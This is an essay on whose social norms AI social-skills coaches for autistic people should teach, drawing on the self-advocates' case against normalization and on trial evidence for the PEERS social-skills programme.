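# Whose social norms an AI social-skills coach should teach

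## What an AI social-skills coach is and where it chooses a norm

An AI social-skills coach is software that uses artificial intelligence to advise people on their social behaviour, help them rehearse it, or grade it. Some coaches serve one purpose, such as practising small talk or a hard conversation with a client. Others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people use this way. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. The usual argument for building these coaches is that they give more people access to training. *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) points out that expert training is expensive and trained coaches are scarce, so most people never get to practise with one.

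Many of these tools are meant for autistic people. Autism is a lifelong difference in development that affects, among other things, how a person communicates and processes sensory information. Autism and ADHD are both forms of neurodivergence, which means having a mind that differs from the majority's. People in the majority are called neurotypical, and a neurotype is a broad kind of mind, such as autistic or neurotypical. To correct anyone, a coach needs an idea of correct behaviour, which it has to get from some source.

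### Five kinds of tool

Scripted drills are the most rigid. Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, shows the user a statement, such as one about being tired and unable to concentrate. The user classifies it as positive, neutral or negative, receives a grade for that choice, and then writes an empathetic reply, which Noora approves or gently corrects. According to *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the opening statements come from a fixed pool of 330, so the model doesn't generate new ones. The model has more freedom in its feedback.

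A role-play tool with a mentor has two parts. One plays a character who talks with the learner, and the other comments on how the learner is doing. Ziems and colleagues call these the AI Partner and the AI Mentor. Their example, CARE, trains novice counsellors, who talk to simulated clients and get suggestions for better replies.

General chatbots have no lesson plan. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* gives "How do I make friends at work?" as a typical question and describes a study in which 11 autistic people tried advice from a chatbot and one other source.

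Other tools work on messages, including two in goblin.tools, a free collection of small programs mostly for neurodivergent people. According to the K20 Center, an education centre at the University of Oklahoma, the Judge explains the possible tone of a text or suggests a response. The Formalizer rewrites a text to be more polite, professional or sociable, among other settings listed on the lesson page *goblin tools*. The maker warns that the output is "only guesswork".

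Lastly, some tools label emotions. Superpower Glass, a wearable device covered in the review *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, recognises facial expressions and gives autistic children feedback about them in real time.

### Norms, masking and two models of disability

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave, which the group enforces by approval or disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a more exact and influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning isn't a social norm on this account, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Answering a complaint with sympathy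 often is, since a person may privately find it pointless and still do it because she thinks others expect it of her.

Masking means hiding or suppressing one's neurodivergent traits to be accepted. In *Chasing Shadows*, Rudberg Selin, Unéus and Knudsen (2026) give the examples of altering one's body language and constantly monitoring one's own face. They write that most people manage the impression they make to some extent, but neurodivergent people rarely have a choice; when someone does choose to mask in a particular situation, it can give them safety and a sense of control. Passing means being taken for neurotypical, which is the aim of masking but not always the result. Normalization is the goal of making a person look or act more like the majority for its own sake.

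Whether that goal seems sensible depends partly on where one locates the problem. The medical model of disability locates it in the person. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) follows this model, as clinical papers generally do, when it opens by defining autism through "persistent deficits in social communication". The social model locates the problem in the relation between the person and her surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* separates two strands of the social model. One treats disabled people as a minority that suffers discrimination. The other describes a mismatch between human variety and institutions that planned for too little of it. This second strand fits conversation well, since a blunt speaker has more trouble in an office where people hear bluntness as coldness than in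 one where they don't.

According to the encyclopedia entry, a policy such as "train the person" or "change the office" does not follow directly from the medical or social model, because identifying the cause of a disadvantage does not settle how to remedy it. Changing the individual may sometimes be the quickest way to escape a disadvantage that society created, and whether it is fair to ask for that change is a moral question that neither model settles. Critics also object that strong versions of the social model understate the difficulties a condition itself causes.

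The two models also affect word choice. "Person with autism" is person-first wording, which many clinicians and families have favoured because it puts the person ahead of the diagnosis. "Autistic person" is identity-first wording. Many self-advocates (autistic people who speak publicly on their own behalf), though not all, ask for it because they regard autism as part of who they are. Identity-first wording is the better default here, because it would be odd to discuss who may correct whom while overruling the people being corrected about what to call them.

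Most of the evidence about coaching neurodivergent people concerns autism, and findings about autistic adults may not apply to people with ADHD or dyslexia. Even for autism, there is little evidence. Sohn and colleagues searched five databases up to February 2025 for studies of generative AI (AI that produces text, speech or images) in autism care and found ten that met their criteria.

### Six points where a norm enters

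In a hypothetical exchange, a colleague says, "I'm so tired lately," and the user replies, "You should sleep more." The coach marks the reply wrong and suggests "That sounds rough. Is something keeping you up?" That judgment depends on six separate choices.

A coach's target behaviour is the specific behaviour it tries to increase or reduce. Here it was "responding with empathy", which the developer took to mean acknowledging the other person's feeling aloud. The blog post Autism Answers Back's *Noora* objects that this step in the real drill equates empathy with a particular set of neurotypical signals. If the drill teaches only a way of showing empathy, the red mark is about style, since the user may have felt plenty of empathy and shown it by offering a remedy. A different target would change the grade. *Learning social skills* (theoriesofminds, 2016), written for an online discussion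 among autistic people, defined social skills as "skills that help you interact with other people more effectively". By that definition, nobody can grade the reply before knowing what the user wanted from the conversation and whether she got it.

The developer also chose the colleague's remark. In a drill like Noora, the practice scenarios are meant to elicit empathetic responses, so a remark about being tired is always an appeal for sympathy. At work, the same remark might explain a late report or invite advice. The scenario also leaves out whether the colleague asked for anything, which matters a good deal in some places. Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Solicitation matters*, found that Japanese participants hesitated to support even family and close friends who had not asked for it, although they could see the need, while Americans did not hesitate. The questionnaire covered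 hypothetical stress among people who were close to each other, so it is only suggestive about colleagues. A developer who used it as a guide might well give the highest score to a reply that says very little.

The coach also chooses a norm when it presents a model answer, the reply it treats as correct. "That sounds rough" is a good reply, but presenting it alone makes it the standard against which every other reply is judged. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), a study of AI-guided dialogue about bias, compared ways of steering users and concluded that no design is neutral, because defaults and suggested phrasings always influence users in some direction. Its results favoured offering several examples that people could adapt or ignore. If the coach showed three model answers, including a practical suggestion in a softer tone ("Would an early night help?"), the user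 would learn that her idea was acceptable but her phrasing was risky.

The rubric, the written criteria for grading, turns the preference into numbers. It might give a point for naming the feeling and a point for a follow-up question, and subtract a point for unrequested advice, so "You should sleep more" would score minus one. Another developer's rubric might give a point each for relevance, clarity and a step the listener can act on, so the same reply would score three out of three. Neither rubric contains a mistake, and a user who saw only the score could not tell which rubric had been used.

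Rubrics that prefer sympathy to solutions have a sound basis in counselling. Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) describes how therapist supervisors annotated support conversations for CARE, using an established framework of helping skills, and how the developers then tuned the mentor on those critiques. In a 90-person trial, learners who received its feedback became more empathetic and client-centred, whereas those who practised without feedback leaned towards proposing solutions. That is progress for a counsellor, because the profession has reasons for letting clients find their own answers, but those reasons do not obviously apply to a casual remark between colleagues. Unexpectedly, *Social Support in Two Cultures* found that problem-solving help left Japanese raters feeling less calm and less competent, an effect it labels "officiousness". A rubric drawn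 from that setting would also fail the user's reply, but for presuming to fix her colleague, so she would need a different correction. In a group where people show concern through plain instructions, the reply would pass. Goyal and Savani (2026), in *What to Consider Before Giving Advice on a Global Team*, report that American, Chinese and Indian employees can take the same guidance in dramatically different ways.

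If the tool includes a simulated partner, the imaginary colleague's reaction teaches the user as much as the grade does. She will infer that she did harm if the colleague falls into a hurt silence, but not if he answers with a cheerful "Ha, true". Developers write these reactions, at least in outline. CARE's developers and their expert advisers wrote rules for each simulated client, such as "show initial skepticism about seeking help", and the system checks every response against the rules and replaces any that breaks one. They did this because language models are by default too agreeable to practise on. An agreeable colleague would have let "You should sleep more" pass without comment. *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, in Scientific American, quotes a similar complaint from an autistic man who rehearses conversations on the companion app Paradot, where he says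 the characters "say 'yes' to everything".

The partner also has a neurotype, even if no one specified it. An autistic colleague might have taken the advice exactly as the user meant it. The double empathy thesis holds that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so a developer could just as reasonably coach the non-autistic colleague as the user. *NeuroWise* (2026) describes a system that coaches neurotypical people.

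The language model fills in whatever the developer leaves open, based on its training. Suppose the user protests that sleep really would help, and the coach replies, without any script from the developer, that people usually want to feel heard first. "People" here roughly means whoever predominates in the training text, and the user can't check whether her colleagues are among them. Several findings suggest that these defaults favor neurotypical norms. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites an analysis of 61 Reddit groups in which neurodivergent users often found chatbot output too neurotypical and wrote instructions to work around it, though people who post about a tool are not a random sample of its users. *Cripping AI* (2026) cites research showing that models encode stereotypes, such as that autistic people have social challenges. In *Assessing AI-Generated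 Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all relied heavily on medical terminology when they wrote about autism. A coach with such defaults could treat a user's disagreement with its advice as a symptom.

The makers of some tools cannot see all six points. A reviewer can ask to read a scripted drill's target, scenario list and rubric. With a general chatbot, there may be nothing to read except the user's question, and the model's defaults settle the other five points. A rewriting tool's model answer is implicit in a button marked "polite", and an emotion labeller's is implicit in its list of permitted labels. The points can also conflict. If a developer rewrites the rubric to accept direct advice but keeps a simulated colleague who sulks when given it, the tool will score direct advice as acceptable while still teaching users to avoid it.

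### What the red mark leaves unsaid

Calling a user's reply to a colleague "wrong" can mean that the colleague's group expects something else, that the reply will have bad consequences for the user, or that she ought not to have said it. These claims need different support, and a coach that says only that the reply was wrong makes all three at once.

What a group expects is an empirical question, but people can misjudge what others in their group think. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A developer who asks office workers what their colleagues expect may therefore collect a norm that hardly any of them hold, and the coach will then teach it to newcomers.

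What happens to people who depart from the expectation is also an empirical question, but opinion surveys don't measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules maintained by social sanctions and pressure, and that pressure varies widely. The colleague may soon forget the remark, or he may stop confiding in the user or mention her manner to the person who writes her appraisal. Breaking a norm that few people hold can still harm the user if one of those few is her manager.

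Neither answer shows whether anyone ought to conform. Groups have upheld norms that discriminated against women and minorities, and norms that most of their own members disliked. A likely penalty gives the user a prudent reason to adapt, sometimes a strong one, but it does not show that the penalty is fair or that she should be the one to change. A coach could keep these questions separate. It could tell the user that many people in offices like hers hear quick advice as a brush-off, explain what consequences that tends to have and how good the evidence is, and then ask whether she wants to practise another reply.

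## Deciding whether a behaviour should be taught: the case against normalization

Before a coach can teach a behaviour, its developer has to decide that the behaviour is worth practising. Autistic self-advocates have argued in detail that making a person look typical is not by itself a reason to train her. They developed this argument against therapists, before chatbots could coach anyone.

### A quarrel with behavioural therapy

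The therapy at issue was mostly applied behaviour analysis (ABA), which uses rewards and, especially in its early decades, punishments to change a child's visible behaviour. Robinson, in *ABA, Autism Interventions and Ethics*, traces it to O. Ivar Lovaas at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1960s and 1970s, when practitioners relied heavily on shouting, slaps and electric shocks. The field has since moved away from violent punishment. Robinson, who works for the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), a US organisation run by and for autistic people, objects that ABA still aims to make autistic children look and act non-autistic.

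The self-advocates objected to the goal, so gentler methods didn't satisfy them. ASAN regards "new ABA" as less brutal than the old but no more ethical. The argument has since reached the people who design therapies. In *Autistic Self-Advocacy and the Neurodiversity Movement*, Leadbitter, Buckle and colleagues (2021) urge researchers on early intervention to move away from normative aims. In *At a Crossroads*, Dawson, Franz and Brandsen (2022) reconsider the goals of early behavioural therapy, on the view that many autistic difficulties come from a poor fit with society's expectations.

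### The argument, premise by premise

The fullest statement for general readers is ASAN's *For Whose Benefit?*, a 2021 report on autism services. Ne'eman (2021), in *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"*, applies the argument to the questionnaires that researchers use to judge whether a therapy worked. Ne'eman, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *A Passing Problem*, turn it into a test for research ethics. Ari Ne'eman co-founded ASAN and directed it until 2016, so these texts state one position and shouldn't count as three independent findings. Put as premises, it goes roughly like this:

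1. Pressure to pass as non-autistic harms autistic people.
2. Many of the traits that services try to remove harm nobody, and cause trouble only because other people look down on them.
3. A service that counts such a trait as a failure puts people under pressure to pass.
4. Nobody should apply that pressure without a benefit to the autistic person, and appeasing other people's prejudice doesn't count as one.
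5. So a service should target a trait only for a purpose other than typical appearance, and only by the means that burden the person least.

The claim about harm rests partly on studies that link passing to suicidality, burnout and distress. These associations don't establish how much of the harm comes from passing and how much from whatever made passing seem necessary. *A Passing Problem* also proposes several ways the harm could arise. Training in eye contact takes time from more useful skills, and ABA's proponents urge 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week. Policing one's voice and movements all day is tiring. A person who is always the one to change may conclude that every misunderstanding is her fault. The imitation may also fail because other people find it inauthentic.

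The claim that many traits harm nobody is easier to check, since it can be done one trait at a time. Ne'eman's examples include lack of eye contact, unusual intonation, and the hand-flapping and rocking known as stimming, which autistic people generally do for pleasure or to steady themselves. He thinks therapists should address self-injury, however, and ASAN makes the same distinction. ASAN's plain-language edition gives the example of Jason, who stims by hitting his head, gets headaches and worries about his brain. He wants another way to stim, and the suggestion is that he keep stimming but hit a pillow instead.

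The premise about counting traits as failures applies most directly to software. One widely used questionnaire, the SRS-2, includes an item about speaking with "less inflection of voice than most people demonstrate". Another, the PDDBI, includes one about whether a child flaps his hands. Tricare, the US military's health programme, requires ABA providers to submit the PDDBI every six months when they request authorisation for more therapy, so a therapist has a practical reason to work on the flapping whether or not it bothers the child. Likewise, if a coach's rubric takes off a point for a flat voice, the user will work on her voice. Though *A Passing Problem* criticises the questionnaires, it approves of the SRS-2 items on whether a child can communicate feelings and has difficulty making friends, which suggests that a reviewer should go through a rubric line by line.

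Most of the disagreement is about the moral premise that prejudice can't justify the pressure. Ne'eman complains that critics have had to show why a given trait doesn't need suppressing. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that professionals avoid demanding that autistic people pass as non-autistic unless the demand prevents harm and no other way of preventing it would be easier on the person.

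How much of this applies to an AI coach depends on who chose the coach. *A Passing Problem* holds that demands to pass do more damage in a clinic than in ordinary life, because the professional has power over the client, the client often hasn't consented, and the demand applies everywhere and all the time. Adults who install an app themselves can delete it, unlike pupils whose school assigns one or employees whose manager reads the scores.

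### Four questions for a target behaviour

The test in *A Passing Problem* was meant for institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. A treatment goal must have a "beneficial non-passing purpose", and it must be the least burdensome means of achieving that purpose. A developer can turn this into four questions about any target behaviour:

1. What is the purpose, other than looking typical?
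2. Does the behaviour really serve that purpose?
3. Would something else serve it with less burden on the user, including a change in her surroundings or in other people?
4. Who bears the cost?

"Colleagues will respond better" is not a sufficient purpose for teaching a behaviour, because it would justify training anyone to do anything colleagues happen to like. The paper says that accepting it would make the requirement "a dead letter". Other people's wishes count only if they rest on something besides stigma. In the paper's turn-taking example, someone who drifts away from a friend because she never gets to speak has a reasonable wish for a two-way conversation, whereas someone who drifts away because of hand-flapping is acting on a prejudice. ASAN suggests also asking whether the service would seem acceptable if a non-autistic person received it. For example, few managers would send non-autistic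 staff on a course to stop them looking out of the window while they think.

The paper expects communication to be the most difficult area, because it involves two people and skill is often hard to separate from taste. As a rule of thumb, it suggests asking whether a trait would obstruct communication across a broad range of contexts. Ignoring someone's wish for personal space would, but a monotonous voice wouldn't. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that if a reasonable person can envision any circumstance in which the trait would not interfere, changing the autistic person is probably not the least burdensome option. The "broad range" test is usable, but the stronger one goes too far. It would also count against teaching turn-taking, which the paper wants to keep, because in some families everybody talks at once and nobody minds.

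### Eye contact, clarification, support and small talk

The usual case for teaching autistic people to make eye contact fails. People usually defend eye contact as a way to show attention and to read the other person's face. According to *A Passing Problem*, autistic people don't get the same information from it as others do, find it distressing, and can signal attention by other means. So it is a poor way for them to read faces, and there are easier ways to show attention, such as nodding or telling a colleague, "I listen better when I'm looking at my notes." A user trained to make eye contact would find the effort a strain in every conversation, and might take in less of what people tell her. A coach that watches through a webcam should not, by default, lower her score when she looks away.

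Asking for clarification passes almost as easily. A user who asks "Do you need the final figures on Friday, or a draft?" is more likely to do the right work. The question isn't camouflage, since asking more questions than her colleagues do may well make her stand out. There is a less burdensome alternative, however. ASAN holds that non-autistic people share the duty to repair breakdowns in communication, and if a manager's instructions are always vague, clear written ones would spare the user from having to ask. The coach can't make the manager write them, so in the meantime it should teach her to ask. But it shouldn't take off points because she asked twice or didn't apologize, since that would grade how she comes across instead of whether she found out what she needed.

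Helping an upset colleague feel less alone has nothing to do with looking typical. *A Passing Problem* counts only benefits to the autistic person, though, so the user also needs a stake of her own. She usually has one, because she likes him or wants a working relationship in which people look after each other. The coach can therefore teach this aim, but whether saying "That sounds rough" achieves it depends on the colleague, who may prefer to be left alone. Grading her for a sympathetic face or a warm tone would repeat the mistake about eye contact.

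A lighter option is for the user to ask him, "Do you want ideas, or do you just want to tell someone?" The user then doesn't have to guess. Answering takes some effort from a person who is already upset, and the paper's definition of burden leaves that effort out because it covers only the autistic person. A few seconds of his effort seems reasonable to ask, but a developer who thinks so should recognize that she is making a judgment about fairness that goes beyond applying the definition. A lesson could include the question among its model answers.

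Small talk is the hardest of the four. People chat about the weekend to make friends, to pick up news, to show goodwill, or to avoid seeming odd. Only avoiding seeming odd is passing, but the same remark about the weather can serve all these purposes. If a user wants to make friends at work, that purpose is real, and the coach can look for easier ways to pursue it, such as lunch with one person who shares an interest. If she wants to do her job and go home, almost the only purpose left is to make her colleagues think better of her.

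Colleagues' liking for small talk could be seen as a prejudice or as a reasonable wish for some reciprocity. A colleague who never gets an answer to "good morning" has some cause to feel ignored, while one who takes offence at silence in a lift may just be used to chatter. The four questions can't settle the matter, however carefully they are worded, because people disagree about what colleagues owe each other. The coach should probably offer small talk as an optional lesson and leave it out of the score that every user receives.

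### What if the person wants to pass?

Autistic adults do ask for help with fitting in, and the movement against normalization, which was founded on self-determination, doesn't refuse them. Ne'eman accepts that someone may choose to pass in a particular situation, for example to avoid prejudice, and asks only that this remain a personal choice and not become an expectation built into a measure. *A Passing Problem* says that an autistic person may reasonably work on eye contact for a job interview. ASAN doesn't object to interview training, especially if non-autistic people can take the same class, and its plain-language edition accepts classes on healthy ways to disagree with friends. The argument therefore limits what a coach may impose but lets an adult user ask for nearly anything.

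People in the movement still disagree about whether passing can ever be a benefit. *A Passing Problem* discusses the autism researcher Patrick Dwyer, who would decide whether to change the person or her surroundings by asking which does more for her quality of life. Dwyer doesn't endorse normalization, but his standard allows that passing may sometimes make a life better. The paper excludes that possibility for clinical programmes, because a clinic's demand to pass tends to cover everything a person does, while a person who chooses to pass does so for an hour or an occasion. That reason is weak when an adult has opened the software herself, so Dwyer's standard seems better there. But she needs a real choice, and if the only setting is "sound more natural", the developer has already chosen for her.

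Employment is a harder case for the argument, because keeping a job is a good purpose and sometimes requires passing as typical. One could then defend teaching someone to look typical as a means of earning an income. *A Passing Problem* rules out this defence because the employer's reaction rests on stigma. That rule makes sense for a review board, since otherwise every therapist could justify normalization by citing the child's future career, but it is not much use to someone who has rent to pay. The exception for job interviews is a partial concession to this problem.

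It is better here to look for a less burdensome means. Perhaps the user could explain to her manager why she looks away, ask for written briefings, or move to a role with fewer client meetings, though any of these may be unavailable or risky. If she still decides to mask in the Monday meeting, the coach can help her do that, but it has no reason to correct her for the rest of the week. It should also avoid promising that masking will help. The paper calls it dubious that appearing more typical wins people acceptance, and if that is right, she could bear the strain and still lose the job.

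ASAN says autistic people may need help to interpret social situations and think through a response. It wants services to give them "neutral information for navigating social interactions" so that they can decide what to do with it. A developer who left norms out altogether would be taking the argument against normalization too far, because someone who doesn't know that interviewers notice eye contact can't decide what to do about it. ASAN objects to training people to "act neurotypical" and to assuming that a situation has one correct answer. A coach that followed its advice would not rank possible replies by how typical they sound.

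Neutral information is harder to provide than ASAN's phrase suggests. A coach that warns a user about her bluntness every day but never mentions that masking might harm her is steering her, even if its wording is mild. Some people also need more than information. A user may understand what an interviewer expects and still want ten rehearsals, which is consistent with the argument if she asks for them.

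Children can't always make that choice, and ASAN lets adults set some goals against a person's wishes. Its example is Marco, who runs into the street on the way to school and doesn't want to learn to cross safely. His teacher explains why it matters, practises with him at the crosswalk and lets him take breaks. Few social penalties are comparable to being hit by a car, so a school that assigns a coach could hardly use Marco's case to justify lessons in small talk, though it might use it to justify teaching a rule against hitting.

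### Who speaks for autistic people?

One can accept the reasoning but still question whom the self-advocates represent. *Ethical Advocacy Across the Autism Spectrum* (McCoy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault called partial representation, in which someone claims to represent a group but properly engages with only part of it. In *When Autism Advocacy Is "Partial"* (2020), Lutz, who co-wrote that paper, reduces most of the quarrels in the autism community to one question: should parents or autistic self-advocates decide what is best for people who can't speak for themselves?

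Those people are a sizeable minority. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that nearly 17 percent of autistic 8-year-olds have profound autism, down from 27 percent under an earlier, looser definition. The new definition requires everyday skills far below the child's age and either an IQ under 50 or little or no speech. Pitney's *Defining Profound Autism* (2026) quotes a consensus study's finding that most recent autism research has concentrated on people with strong language and cognitive abilities. VQR's *Profound Autism, Visible* (2026), a photo essay with text by Lutz, describes a patient in an Illinois hospital who is bruised from punching himself in the face and whose hands are strapped to the bed rails to stop him attacking the nurses or his mother. A debate about eye contact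 must seem remote to a family in that position.

The self-advocates' best answer is that the decision to treat a trait should depend on the trait, not on who has it. By that test, self-injury is worth treating in anyone, while harmless hand-flapping never is. Ne'eman says that neurodiversity advocates generally support teaching adaptive skills, the practical skills of daily life, and sees nothing in their position against treating a child who bangs his head. Some critics would apply the case against passing only to people with enough social ability to feel the pressure to pass. *A Passing Problem* makes a good reply, that time wasted on looking typical probably does more harm to a child who needs more help with everything else. It also makes a weaker one, that there is no reason to believe such training tires severely impaired people any less. It cites no research showing that the strain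 is the same, and reports of the strain of masking are likely to come from people who are able to describe it.

Self-advocates also deny that everyone with little or no speech needs a spokesperson. Kapp (2023), in *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"*, reviews research on minimally speaking autistic people and concludes that they can communicate, especially with responsive partners, and can advocate for themselves. Chapman and Veit (2020), in *Representing the Autism Spectrum*, point to people who learned to type after years of being thought unable to communicate. Some of these people now write about autism and reject the idea of a cure. Chapman and Veit would put such nonverbal writers at the centre of the debate, and are wary of both carers and fluent self-advocates who speak for people unlike themselves. Their evidence is thin. They write that Naoki Higashida, one of their main examples,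 "purportedly" learned to type independently, and they acknowledge that nobody has studied how many nonverbal writers share his view.

Some parents go further than McCoy and colleagues. Pitney quotes one who says that anyone able to challenge autism research isn't autistic on any scale he cares about. By that standard, no autistic person's objection could count, because making it would disqualify her. ASAN objects to the term "profound autism". In a September 2026 statement, which Pulrang (2026) quotes in *9/22/26*, it also objects to the ideas behind the term. Richardson and Sharp, in *Meaningful Fissures*, see some value in parents and self-advocates pursuing different agendas, and a developer doesn't have to pick one side to speak for everyone.

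The developer has to consult people whose advice suits the tool's users. A coach that comments on workplace messages is for people who read and write, so fluent self-advocates are reasonable people to consult. They are a less obvious authority on a communication aid for children who don't speak. For that, the developer should ask the children, in whatever way they communicate, as well as their families. *A Passing Problem* recommends consulting several autistic representatives, preferably with experience in self-advocacy organisations, though it notes that relying on community leaders may not produce a diverse group.

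A reviewer should also be careful with the phrase "autistic people reject this". ASAN based its report on what autistic people have said and written about services, which favours those who comment publicly. Baiden, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, asked autistic adults directly and heard similar criticisms, but their findings don't tell a developer what the users of her own coach want. The argument about harmless traits doesn't depend on how many people object. If nobody can name any harm in a flat voice, a rubric shouldn't take off a point for it.

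## Weighing what fitting in gains and what it costs

Most social-skills teaching assumes that fitting in benefits people, while the argument against normalization depends on the claim that it harms them. Researchers have tested both claims, but almost always in separate studies with different kinds of people. The best evidence of benefits comes from classes with human teachers, which have a much longer record than AI coaches.

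### What PEERS teaches

The best-studied class is PEERS, the Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills, which Elizabeth Laugeson and her colleagues developed at the University of California, Los Angeles. It is for autistic teenagers who have no intellectual disability and want help making and keeping friends. In the usual version, a group meets for 90 minutes a week over 14 weeks, while their parents attend a class on how to coach them at home. *Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills (PEERS®) for Italy* (Fatta, Laugeson and colleagues, 2024) lists the lessons, including trading information in conversation, joining and leaving a group, using humour, hosting a get-together, and handling teasing, bullying and rumours.

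The leaders teach concrete rules, such as "don't be an interviewer", which warns against asking question after question. They act out good and bad versions of each skill, ask what the other person was probably thinking, and have the teenagers rehearse. For homework, the teenagers try the skill on real people.

Some PEERS lessons meet the two-part test for treatment goals (a purpose other than passing, and the least burdensome means) better than others. Learning how to invite someone over has nothing to do with looking typical. Responding to gossip by acting amazed, which the American version recommends, is a performance, though it may well protect the teenager. The trials test the whole package, so a developer can't learn from them which lessons helped. A developer who copies the rules into an app without the group, the parents or the homework also can't assume the same results.

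### Learning the rules and making friends

People who take PEERS learn what it teaches. In the Italian trial, Fatta and colleagues randomly assigned 37 autistic adolescents to an online version of the course or to a waiting list. On a 30-question test of social knowledge, the course group's average rose from 16.1 to 25.4, while the waiting-list group's went from 15.8 to 16.6.

Płatos, Wojaczek and Laugeson (2023), in *Fostering Friendship and Dating Skills Among Adults on the Autism Spectrum*, give an example question from the young-adult version of the test: whether you should discuss your dating history with someone you have just started dating. The answer marked correct is to avoid the subject. Each question has two possible answers, so a person who guessed throughout would score about 15, which is roughly where their participants began.

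Non-autistic teenagers don't seem to know the answers either. In *Perceived and Observed Treatment Gains Following PEERS*, a preliminary study with Latinx adolescents, autistic and non-autistic teenagers scored about the same on the test before the autistic group took the course. Afterwards, the autistic group scored higher. The test seems to measure how well someone has learned PEERS rather than what non-autistic teenagers know about friendship. A developer who quizzed users on the coach's own model answers would probably see a similar gain, but it wouldn't show that anyone's social life had improved.

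Gates, Kang and Lerner (2017), in *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled trials of social skills groups and separated what participants reported learning from what they reported doing. The effect on knowledge was large, at 1.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). The effect on behaviour was 0.28 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in those data.

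Researchers often measure friendship by counting get-togethers. The Italian teenagers who took the course hosted more of them but didn't receive significantly more invitations. Some of the extra hosting may have been homework, since PEERS assigns socializing, whereas an invitation depends on someone else wanting the person there. Płatos and colleagues had only 15 young adults in their main analysis. Parents of those who took the course reported a median rise of four get-togethers a month, compared with zero for the waiting list, but the young adults' own counts showed no difference between the groups.

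A Polish trial with 29 adolescents, *Effects of Social Skills Training for Adolescents on the Autism Spectrum*, had a better result. Those who took the course reported an average of 1.3 get-togethers before it and 4.5 after, while the average for those who waited fell from 2.3 to 1.3. Zheng (2021) pooled nine PEERS studies and found benefits on every kind of measure, with the largest effect on knowledge and the smallest on the frequency of get-togethers. This evidence suggests that PEERS does more than teach rules, but it gets weaker as the outcome gets closer to friendship.

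### Who notices the improvement

Parents tend to see large gains. Wolstencroft, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Group Social Skills Interventions, and Meta-analysis of Outcomes*, included only trials that used one of two parent questionnaires, and found large improvements on one and moderate improvements on the other. But parents know whether their child took the course, and in PEERS they have spent weeks helping to deliver it. van Pelt, Idris and colleagues (2020), in *The ACCEPT-study*, warn that this effort could bias their ratings in either direction. They add that earlier trials of the parent-assisted course used waiting lists for comparison. Teenagers on a waiting list miss out on weekly company and attention from professionals as well as the rules, so these trials can't show which of these made the difference.

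Idris, van Pelt and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version*, addressed that problem by giving the comparison group a course too. They randomly assigned 106 adolescents to PEERS or to ROAD, a course of equal length about self-knowledge, self-acceptance, planning and sexuality. ROAD had no role-play, though one session covered making friends. The main measure was a three-minute conversation with an unfamiliar non-autistic peer, which coders scored from video without knowing which course the adolescent had taken.

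PEERS had no advantage over ROAD on that measure. Both groups got better at starting and ending the conversation, and at building rapport. Idris and colleagues suggest that ROAD may have made its participants more comfortable with themselves, which showed in how they talked. Both groups may also have got used to the test, which the study can't rule out because it had no untreated group.

PEERS did better on the questionnaires. The adolescents who took it reported larger gains in social skills than the ROAD group did, and so did their parents. Teachers, who weren't supposed to know which course a pupil had taken, reported no difference, but few of them replied. The trial was also smaller than planned. Idris and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 participants to detect a medium-sized advantage, but only 59 adolescents took part in the follow-up, so the researchers could have missed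 a modest one.

Płatos and colleagues cite an earlier trial with a similar result, in which skills training for autistic adults did no better than a group that met only to socialize. If some of the benefit comes from spending time with people who accept you, a person practising alone with an app won't get that part.

Published trials may also overstate the benefits, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. *A systematic review of implicit versus explicit social skills* (2024) covers trials of social-skills groups for autistic children and adolescents. After a statistical correction for this publication bias, the groups had no overall effect, although separate analyses still showed small gains in ratings by participants, parents and researchers.

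One trial covered in *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials* used a more persuasive measure, the adolescents' progress toward social goals that mattered to them personally. Assessors who didn't know who had received the training judged that the trained group made more progress. This is only one trial, but a developer could use the same kind of measure.

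### The penalty for standing out

People are penalized for seeming different. Walsh, Linehan and Ryan (2025), in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, cite research suggesting that non-autistic people form less positive first impressions of autistic people, possibly because they misread them. Finn, one of the autistic young adults the researchers spoke to, said that when he misjudges a situation people look at him as if to say, "Who the hell is he?"

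The Dutch conversation test could hardly show whether PEERS reduces this penalty, because the researchers had told the unfamiliar peer to be warm, friendly and interested, and to smile. These instructions made the conversations comparable, but a new colleague wouldn't have them. To claim that coaching improves first impressions, a developer would need ratings from strangers who behaved naturally and didn't know who had practised.

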